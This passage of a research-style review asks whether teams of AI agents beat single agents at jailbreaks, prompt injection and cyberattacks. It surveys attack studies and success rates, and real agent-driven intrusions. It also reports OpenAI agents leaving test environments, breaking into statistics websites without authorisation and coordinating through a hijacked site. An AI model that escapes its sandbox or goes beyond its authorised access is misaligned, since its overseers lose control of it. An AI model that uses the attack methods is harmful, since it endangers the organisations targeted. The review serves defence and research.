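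By contrast, *PublicAgent* (2025) found that specialists can help. The researchers removed one specialist at a time from a system for analysing public data and left the orchestrator to do the missing work. They tested each version on 50 questions with five underlying models, and judges compared its reports with the full team's. Without the analysis specialist, the system lost between 76% and 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and without the specialist that finds data, it lost between 79.5% and 98%.

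This is a better test than deleting the work, but unless the orchestrator also received the missing specialist's instructions, the team lost both those instructions and a separate context. When *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* kept the instructions but merged the contexts, the advantage of separate agents largely disappeared. None of the ablations of Mastermind, SARGE or Mao and colleagues' team makes that comparison for an attack.

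## Can one capable model replace a team?

If a team's roles mostly make up for weaknesses in the underlying model, a strong enough model should manage without them. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models as single attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before replying. Each attacker received a harmful request and general instructions for persuading the target, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine models, with no planner, optimiser or judge to help it during the conversation. Three models scored the replies for harm from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

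The headline attack success rate (ASR) of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a score of 5 at least once, with any pairing of attacker and target. Each request was tried in 36 pairings of ten turns, which gave it up to 360 chances, so the figure is not the chance that one model jailbreaks another.

DeepSeek-R1 got a maximally harmful answer (a score of 5) from at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 on 13%. At least one of the four attackers got such an answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, from GPT-4o on 61% and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3% (two requests). When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a maximally harmful answer to more than 4.3% of them.

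So a capable model can jailbreak many others by itself, but no team attacked the same targets with the same requests. Qwen3's failure shows that a large reasoning model isn't necessarily a good attacker. It often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes got confused and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A second agent that checked its messages might have caught these mistakes, but the other three attackers did well without one.

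### When the target is the more capable model

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rephrases requests using persuasion techniques. Each attack got up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and a classifier that played no part in the attack scored the results.

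Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on this test. For a given target, they fitted the curve

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\,\big(\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's test scores. The median values were $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. An attacker that scores 62%, about the best in the study, would then succeed on 68% of requests to a target that scores 40%, 31% of requests to an equally capable target, and only 9% of requests to one that scores 80%.

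Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their general capability scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Newer models aren't always more robust. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 2.7% of attempts with TAP and PAP succeeded against Claude Fable 5, but 8.2% succeeded against the newer Fable 5.1.

Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether a better judge can make up for a weak attacker. They ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the in-loop judge. Stronger judges were better at picking the most promising prompt, but the success rate over all 25 attempts hardly changed. But a PAIR judge mainly supplies a score, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from detailed written critiques like those that helped PLAGUE and JPRO.

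### Can a team of weaker models close the gap?

The best evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It tests prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight pairs. Each pair starts with a different strategy and shares notes on a whiteboard. All 16 agents can see the best attempts so far and summaries of the other pairs' notes. Each agent can test up to 20 attacks on the target, so the swarm can make up to 320 queries.

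The 100 test scenarios each try to make the target use a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task. The goals are mostly harmless, so a target can't pass just by recognising a dangerous action. A success requires the right tool and almost exactly the right inputs, which a program checks. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each swarm broke within 150 queries:

| Model running the swarm | Target: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
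|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87 | 18 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97 | 69 | 66 | 13 |

Teamwork did not make up for the difference in capability between models. Sixteen cooperating Flash agents broke none of the scenarios against Argon, the strongest of these models, while a swarm of Argon agents broke 13%, rising to 34% with all 320 queries. Swarms of two other weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, broke about 3% within 150 queries.

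Memory did not make up for using a weaker model either. In another experiment, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the swarms began with no stored strategies. Letting them save successful strategies for later scenarios raised the Flash 3.8 swarm's success rate from 9% to 39%, still below the 65% that the stronger Argon swarm achieved without memory. With memory, the Argon swarm reached 95%.

But Kurakin and colleagues don't report testing a single Argon agent with the same number of queries, so we can't tell from the experiment how much Argon gains from working in a swarm. It may gain more than the weaker models do, even if it needs teammates less, because Argon agents looked at the shared list of best attempts more often and moved to promising strategies sooner.

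Outside security, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small models could outperform much larger single agents on tasks such as looking up facts and solving mathematical problems with tools. The capability of the agent directing the team mattered most. No opponent resists the team in these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether a weak team can outwit a strong target.

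### Feedback or more attackers?

A lone attacker can also improve by learning from its failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this in 21 scenarios. In each, the attacker writes part of the material an AI agent has to process and tries to make the agent reveal a secret or make a wrong decision. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked itself and the other two, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the target started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

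In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After up to 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. (The conference abstract gives an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) These models would have appeared almost perfectly secure on a benchmark that scored only the first attempt.

The increase could come from feedback or from having 15 attempts alone. A control experiment on three scenarios gave all attackers 15 attempts but let only some see their earlier attempts and the target's replies. Those with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none of 36. On these scenarios, repeated attempts didn't help without feedback, and a single agent was enough to use the feedback.

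Much of what the attackers learned applied only to the model they had attacked. When Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from successful contests, the messages worked 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on a different one. The attackers also benefited because the target didn't remember earlier rounds. In another test on three scenarios, giving it that memory cut their success rate from 57% to 31%.

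The study also reports that the three attackers' pooled results contain 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best attacker found alone. But the attackers shared nothing, so they weren't a team, and together they had three times as many contests as a single attacker. Two successes counted as the same only if their text was identical. The pooled totals of 25, 30 and 53 for the three targets equal the total number of successful contests, so no two successes were counted as the same.

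The best single attacker had 15, 16 and 24 of these successes in a third of the contests. At the same rate, it would have had about 45, 48 and 72 in all of them. Some of its lead may be luck, since nobody knew beforehand which attacker would do best against each target. Even so, these numbers give no reason to prefer three different attackers to three times as many attempts by the best one.

### Agents that rewrite the attack

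Some recent systems have a capable model improve the attack method rather than write each attack. *Claudini* (2026) does this for attacks that require access to the target's internal workings. In these attacks, an algorithm searches for a string of text that makes the target produce a chosen output. A coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the code and results of more than 30 published algorithms, writes a new one, tests it and tries to improve on it.

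The agent's best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 new requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that filters unsafe content. The best published algorithm succeeded on 47.5% with the same amount of computation per attack. In a prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, even though the agent had developed it on other models. The best older algorithm succeeded 82% of the time.

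Claudini uses one agent per run, but it depends heavily on earlier human work. Most of its progress came from combining parts of known algorithms and adjusting their settings. When the agent started with only one older algorithm, it did much worse, even with internet access.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a system for ordinary jailbreaks that needs no access to the target's internals. One coding agent edits a program that controls how the system writes attacks. After each test, the agent studies which attacks failed and why, forms a hypothesis and changes the program. The system keeps the change only if it improves an overall score, which depends mostly on success, with smaller rewards for variety and for covering more targets and kinds of harm.

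AutoRISE counts as a small team, with the coding agent as planner, because separate models write the jailbreak prompts. But the coding agent does all the research itself. Gautam and colleagues used the system to build a set of 200 prompts. On models that the agent had not attacked during development, the set's average success rate was 17 points higher than that of the strongest existing jailbreak dataset. Building this set and a second one for stronger targets cost $116. The same panel of three judges guided the agent and scored the final results, so some of the measured success may come from exploiting the panel's mistakes. On human-labelled examples, the human labels matched about 91% of the panel's "harmful" verdicts.

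In an ablation, a single agent succeeded more often when it had more freedom to change the program. In the later part of a 30-round experiment against GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new types of attack, and 79% when it could rewrite anything. All three versions used the same agent and the same number of rounds, so the gain came from the added freedom rather than from additional agents.

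AgenticRed designs whole attacking systems. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several candidate systems, using the designs and results of earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues test the candidates on a few requests, then run the best one on a larger set and add it to the archive of earlier systems. The final systems reached success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B (compared with 60% for the best existing method), 98% on Llama-3-8B (88%) and 100% on Qwen3-8B (83%). The researchers also report 100% on GPT-5.1.

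These rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which the evolving systems can consult during an attack. Compared with human labels, the classifier counted a quarter of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT scores on the same three targets averaged 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85 out of 1, well above the older methods' scores but far from the near-perfect success rates. AgenticRed has a single designer, but the systems it designs can have several roles, so its success is not evidence that an attack needs only one agent.

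In all three projects, one agent does the planning in advance and stores it in a program, while X-Teaming's planner makes a new plan for every request. None of the three tested whether several coding agents would have found better methods with the same resources.

### Equal budgets on other tasks

Research outside security has compared teams and single agents on more equal terms. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before its answer. The questions required combining several facts. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while the teams had to divide it. These are average accuracies (%) over four models and two sets of questions:

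| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Agents with different roles in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The teams led only at the lowest limit, which was too small for useful reasoning. The single agent had the highest average at every higher limit, although teams using parallel roles or debate nearly caught up.

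Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team's agents write after reading $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C)\ \ge\ I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. If an agent used everything it read perfectly, it would therefore do at least as well as an agent that saw only the summary.

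Real models don't use long texts perfectly, so a team that filters the text could still outperform a single agent. To test this, the researchers damaged the text before the model read it. The single agent did better when the damage was mild, but the agents working in sequence did better when 70% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones. When the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent still did better. A hacking agent's long logs probably resemble the irrelevant sentences more than the random tokens, so long logs may be a weaker reason to use a team than they seem.

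*PACE* separates three explanations for a team's success. The team may have used its extra computation for more samples (independent attempts), more thinking (one longer attempt) or coordination (agents reading each other's work). To show that coordination helps, a team has to beat a single agent that used at least as much computation on samples or thinking.

In one study that *PACE* re-examines, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time on average, five copies that debated reached 71.5%, and a simple majority vote among five independent answers reached 74.7%. The vote used only the answers that the copies gave before the debate, so the debate took more computation and made the result worse.

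Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons across the nine studies in the analysis, but in 53 of these the advantage also disappeared once the single agent could sample several answers. Teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget. The studies aren't representative of the literature, since six of the nine set out to question the value of teams. Many of the comparisons also matched only one resource, or none, between the two sides.

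### Where teams may still gain

According to *PACE*, coordination can help when agents hold different information, when an outside check can reject bad changes, or when different models make different mistakes. A hacking team could meet all three conditions. Its agents might work on different computers, test whether an exploit works, and run on different models.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a gain. In one *PACE* experiment, five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each received part of the evidence for a question. They answered correctly 18% of the time after a debate and 8% when they voted without discussion. But accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing, when the debate messages came from unrelated questions, and 92.5% when one copy read all the evidence. The agents rarely passed on all their evidence. Stronger models may share information better, but giving everything to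 one agent is the obvious alternative whenever it fits in that agent's context.

Whether a team helps also depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and computing budgets. The best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. By analogy, a team might help to search hundreds of computers for a weakness but get in the way during a break-in where each step depends on the last.

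These findings fit Deng and colleagues' result that the gap between hacking systems was smaller with newer models, but none of the equal-budget studies tested attacks. Repeated attempts help more in attacks than in answering questions. Choosing between independent answers requires a vote, while an attacker that can recognise success needs only one attempt to work, so its chances follow the repeated-attempts formula. But Jain and colleagues' control shows that blind repetition can fail completely against a strong target. An attacker team should therefore be compared with a single attacker that learns from its failures and has the same total budget as the team.

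Such a comparison should also measure time. Sixteen agents working in parallel can finish long before one agent that makes the same number of attempts in sequence, even if they are no more likely to succeed. That speed could matter a great deal to an attacker who expects defenders to notice and respond.

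## What do real attacks by groups of AI agents show?

Spies and criminals already use groups of AI agents to break into computer systems. They don't publish their budgets or run a single agent for comparison, so we can't tell from their attacks whether teamwork helps. But the attacks do show what groups of agents have achieved against real targets and how much human work was needed.

### Five attacks

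In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used its model Claude to spy on companies around the world. According to MSSP Alert's *Google*, a trade-press article, the group tried to break into about 30 companies and succeeded with a few. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made four to six important decisions in each attempt. That is at most about 180 decisions in all, which one or two people could handle. The article doesn't give the number of agents or describe their roles. Anthropic runs the model, so it could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but not necessarily everything that happened on the victims' computers.

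A theft that Google reported in September 2026 went much faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, traced it to an attacker who probably wanted money. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up a group of agents there using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents searched for other vulnerable systems, collected credentials such as passwords and access keys, and fixed technical problems without an operator. They compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Neither article says how many agents took part. Both attribute the mass theft to the agents, but not the original break-in, which may have been the harder step.

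BOSSAI is the best documented of the five. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes how one person in Taiwan ran 12 agents. Some built and maintained the system, others looked for vulnerabilities and attacked, and some of the roles overlapped. The attacker aimed them at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, where the attacker took medical and other personal data.

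The agents also caused the operator a lot of trouble. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and Chinese open models refused too. The operator fell back on local models that had been modified not to refuse. These were less effective and often made mistakes, and the agents produced a lot of output for one person to handle. The operator had also told the agents not to ask for help, so they made decisions that a person might not have, such as skipping a military base in Honduras because they considered it out of scope.

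TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, found another group of agents on one of three servers that attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) compares the three attackers, who relied on AI to different degrees:

| What AI did | When | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole process, with 44 agents | A short period in October 2026 | Tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan |
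| Helped a person to plan and to build tools | 24 days in August and September 2026 | Stole land and business records, Windows credentials and email data |
| Helped a person to write tools | January to October 2026 | Ran at least six campaigns against exposed network devices and servers |

The 44 agents belonged to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing. They handled every stage from exploring a target to copying out data and writing reports. The server held a report on each organisation, all in the same format, and TrendAI concluded that the tool had written them. The reports show that the agents tested the organisations, but not how many they broke into. TrendAI doesn't know which models the agents used.

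A person with an AI assistant committed the clearest theft in the table. The attackers had different goals and targets, though, so this doesn't show that an assistant is more effective than 44 agents.

Google described the fifth case in November 2026. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attackers' system, which Google calls exploit_agent, watches for fixes to widely used software. When a fix appears, the system infers the vulnerability from it, writes an attack and launches it. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack in which no person took part at any stage. The system chains several agents together, but Otto doesn't say how many.

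People still had to build and configure exploit_agent. One of its files contains a comment in Russian explaining where to enter the access keys for the AI models. Google infers from such comments that the hackers spoke Russian. Data on a server the attackers used for preparation pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto does not report the number of successful break-ins.

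### Did all 44 agents do useful work?

A multi-agent system may not use all of its agents. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, CyberStrikeAI never called its second agent and scored lower than two ordinary coding agents.

The CyberStrikeAI used against Japan is very probably the same project that Peng and colleagues describe. Both are open-source penetration-testing tools with the same distinctive name, and The Hacker News links the one used against Japan to earlier attacks on Fortinet's network security devices. But the attacker must have used a different version or different settings, since Peng and colleagues describe one additional agent and TrendAI counted 44. The benchmark result therefore doesn't show how well the 44 agents worked, or whether most of them did anything.

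The number 44 may also reflect a choice by the tool's developers. If a tool comes with 44 predefined roles, anyone who installs it has a 44-agent system, even if a few of those agents do nearly all the work. Similarly, some of BOSSAI's 12 agents only maintained the system and others had overlapping roles, so fewer agents might have achieved the same breaches.

Investigators could use the records that TrendAI and Acronis recovered to help answer this. For each confirmed breach, they could check which agents ran, which findings one agent passed to another, and whether a single agent had found the way in alone. This would be slow, as it was for Peng and colleagues when they read the logs from their benchmark.

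Even a complete record of an attack by a group of agents would not show what a single agent would have done in their place. To find out, researchers would have to rebuild the victims' systems and attack the copies with a single agent that had the same model, tools and budget.

### How reliable are the reports?

Companies that sell security products wrote most of these reports. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes its product AI Threat Defense alongside the news about autonomous attacks. The page with the full findings, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has an invitation to book a product demonstration before the summary. Acronis and Trend Micro also sell protection against attacks. Anthropic sells the model that the spies used, so it benefits from seeming powerful and watchful.

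These companies have a reason to make attacks sound new and alarming, but this doesn't mean they invented the facts. Some of what they report even makes the attacks sound less alarming. Acronis describes the agents' failures at length, and TrendAI says AI hasn't changed the kinds of weakness that attackers exploit. Claims to have found the "first" attack of some kind deserve more caution, because a company can only compare an attack with others it knows about.

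Much of the evidence comes from attackers' own computers. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) reports that the three servers held tools, target lists, results and command histories. Such records show the attack more directly than traces on a victim's network. However, attackers who leave a server exposed are probably more careless than average. More careful attackers might get better results from their agents and never appear in a report.

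The agents' records can also be wrong. Acronis found many examples of agents inventing information, so an attack that an agent logged as successful needs confirmation from the victim.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Cairn, an open-source tool that runs groups of agents, against more than 1,200 online shops. According to the security company NorForge, the attacks affected more than 100 companies. The tractor maker Deere said it had no indication that the hacker had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held none. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier. Victims have reasons to play down a breach, but their accounts matter because a total of 100 companies can clearly include some minor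 breaches.

### Many targets, little time and few people

The Cairn case gives the best idea of what an attack on this scale costs. The hacker broke into roughly 8% of the shops, and each success cost about $50 in tokens. Harrison Dupré summarises a Reuters story whose headline mentions a few thousand dollars, which fits 100 successes at $50 each. The $50 therefore probably includes the cost of failed attempts, so the hacker spent about $4 per shop attacked.

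The successful breaches came after about 23 hours of attacks. If each breach took that long, a single agent would have needed about 96 days to carry out 100 of them in sequence, not counting the shops it failed to break into.

However, attacking many targets at once doesn't require teamwork. The hacker could have finished just as quickly with many single attackers, assigning one agent to each shop with no communication between them. So the cases make it very likely that attackers benefit from having many agents, but they aren't evidence that working together helps the agents.

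For an attacker who doesn't care which targets fall, a team has to justify its cost. With a total budget $M$, a cost of $c$ per target and a success probability of $p$ per target, the expected number of break-ins is

$$E=\frac{M}{c}\,p.$$

With $5,000, a single attacker that costs $4 per shop and succeeds 8% of the time can attack 1,250 shops and break into 100. A team that costs $12 per shop can attack only about 417, so it would have to succeed 24% of the time to break into as many. If the team only doubled the single attacker's success rate, it would break into fewer shops for the same money.

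By contrast, a spy who wants to get into one particular company could easily find it worthwhile to pay three times as much to double the chance of success. Whether teams outperform single attackers therefore matters most for targeted attacks, but the cases provide little evidence about those. The closest is the campaign Anthropic reported, in which the attackers got into only a few of about 30 companies.

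Groups can also work faster on a single target, but usually at a higher price. In *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), a researcher at Cisco's security group Talos cites a rough example from Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which four agents finish a job in half the time one would need and so cost twice as much. In general, $k$ agents that finish $s$ times as fast cost about $k/s$ times as much. Four agents attacking four separate targets avoid this extra cost because they don't have to coordinate or repeat each other's work.

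Paying extra for speed makes sense when time is short. Exploit_agent has to attack before its victims install a fix, and a thief with stolen access has to finish before someone revokes it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". The six-hour theft is an example, although the reports don't show whether the agents shared findings or worked separately at the same time.

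Using groups of agents also saves human labour. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* compares the six-hour theft to the work of a larger group with more resources, and BOSSAI let one person attack hundreds of organisations. But a single agent that works unattended saves labour too, and adding more agents can create work, as BOSSAI's operator found when the output piled up.

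These advantages seem to be attracting many attackers. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of the 1,000 suspected servers hosted AI tools that search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. JPCERT/CC, a Japanese organisation that coordinates responses to cyberattacks, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. The number of suspected servers shows how widely attackers have adopted such tools, but not how often they succeed. The analyst Ken Sajo says such attacks are still at an early stage.

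### Can groups break into better-defended targets?

None of these cases shows that a group of agents can break into a system that one capable agent can't. Many of the victims had ordinary weaknesses. Trend Micro says that attackers still get in through outdated systems and faulty settings, and in TrendAI's second case the attacker found a server that still had its default password. TrendAI concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although attackers can now try thousands at once.

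The attacks with ARTEX, another open-source system of several agents, fit this pattern. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October 2026. Vehent (2026) explains in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the attackers used mid-range open models and familiar techniques, and exploited no previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some of the victims' systems returned sensitive data without properly checking who was asking. The security company CrowdStrike identified ARTEX from configuration files and session records on the attackers' servers.

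Kurakin and colleagues found that swarms of weaker models made almost no progress against the strongest target, but that target had strong defences, and a criminal can look for a weaker one. A laboratory test against a strong target can therefore underestimate how much damage a weak team could do. Tests can also overestimate the danger, because most benchmark tasks have a known solution and nobody tries to stop the attacker.

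Some evidence suggests greater skill. Snorre Fagerland, who investigated the Cairn attacks for NorForge, considered some of the agents' techniques too advanced for a beginner. Vehent notes that Microsoft has also reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to compromise a ConnectWise application shared by many customers. Attacks through a shared supplier can be harder than attacks on an exposed website. But good techniques may come from a good model rather than from cooperation between agents, and Storm-0940 may have been able to carry out its attack without ARTEX.

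Exploit_agent's task also takes skill, since a fix doesn't include instructions for exploiting the flaw. Google's wider figures suggest that AI often fails at this. After developers fixed two vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Google also counted 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may have contributed to this increase, but the totals don't separate AI discoveries from human ones, or teams of agents from single agents.

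The best argument that large groups can do more on one hard problem comes from mathematics. Fetterman points to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. One agent working at the same pace would have needed about 100 years. If an attack needed that much work and the work could be divided, only a large group could finish it in time to be useful. None of the known attacks comes close to that scale on a single target, and attackers, unlike mathematicians, face defenders who can detect them and respond.

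### Agents that nobody sent to attack

Agents have also broken into systems without an attacker directing them. Starting in June 2026, OpenAI models doing internal training and evaluation tasks left their test environments and accessed websites and databases on the public internet. OpenAI says it hadn't authorised this. The activity continued for several months, and Fetterman describes it as an unintended consequence of the agents pursuing their tasks, not a malicious attack.

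In one evaluation, the agents had to answer questions about Australia. When they couldn't find the answers in public sources, they looked for private data. According to *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026), they broke into a website of Australia's health statistics agency and downloaded unpublished statistics. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agents didn't access patient data.

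Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, also linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on Data USA, a site that presents US government statistics. It found a similar attack on a digital library at the University of New Mexico, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents were responsible.

These agents did cooperate. Transluce believes that the same group took over a developer website and used it as a message board while working on benchmark tasks. Fetterman also found that the agents divided up work and adapted when blocked. Criminals' toolkits come with communication channels, but these agents improvised one, so capable agents may not need a designer to organise them into a team.

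Outsiders can check this evidence more easily than most reports of criminal attacks because the agents left traces in public records. The records show that the agents coordinated, but not how much they gained from it.

The incidents also matter for how organisations judge their own risk, which many security teams do by asking who would want to attack them and why. An agent with a question to answer could try to break into any site that might hold the answer, even a statistics website that may seem an unlikely target for thieves.

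### What defenders can do

Automated attacks tend to be noisy. Otto reports that tools such as exploit_agent trade stealth for speed and leave many traces. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success, but they also give defenders more chances to notice. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of triggering an alert, 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of triggering at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who misses one may miss similar ones. Still, in CAESAR's tests, the simulated executive detected the team more often than the single agent.

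An alert sent at midnight is of little use against a theft that takes less than six hours if nobody reads it until morning. Defenders may need to let software suspend an account or disconnect a computer automatically, and accept that it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives detailed advice on responding to intrusions this fast.

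Groups of agents may leave distinctive signs. Fetterman found that OpenAI's agents worked in bursts separated by pauses, probably because they stopped to reason between actions. Their labels also showed how they had divided the work. Some of these signs may appear in attacks with tools such as ARTEX, but criminals have their own infrastructure, which leaves fewer public traces. A defender who relied on one sign would probably miss attacks and block some harmless software. Vehent recommends combining several weak signals instead.

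Reliable access controls work against both single agents and teams. Vehent advises organisations to check on the server, for every request, whether the user may see the data. They should also keep track of the accounts and keys that software uses, since agents can steal and use these without taking over a person's account. Updating old systems, changing default passwords and installing fixes quickly would close many of the openings in these cases. Fast updates matter more now that exploit_agent can start working on an attack as soon as a fix appears.

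Organisations should protect test systems as well as public ones. In Australia, the internet security company Cloudflare blocked two of the agents' attempts, but the agents then got past the protections on a server that developers used for testing changes. A persistent attacker needs only one weak entry point, and an automated attacker can check every entry point with very little effort.

AI companies can make attacks harder by training models to refuse and by closing attackers' accounts. BOSSAI shows that refusals have some effect, because refusals pushed the operator towards weaker models. But those models still took part in attacks on hundreds of organisations, and as Vehent points out, someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no account for a company to close.

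Defenders can also use attack tools on their own systems before criminals do. Several of the tools in these cases are open source and were designed for penetration testing. The benchmark results suggest that an organisation doesn't need to start with dozens of agents, because a good general-purpose coding agent did better than most specialised teams. An organisation could cover a large network by assigning one agent to each system, as criminals already do.
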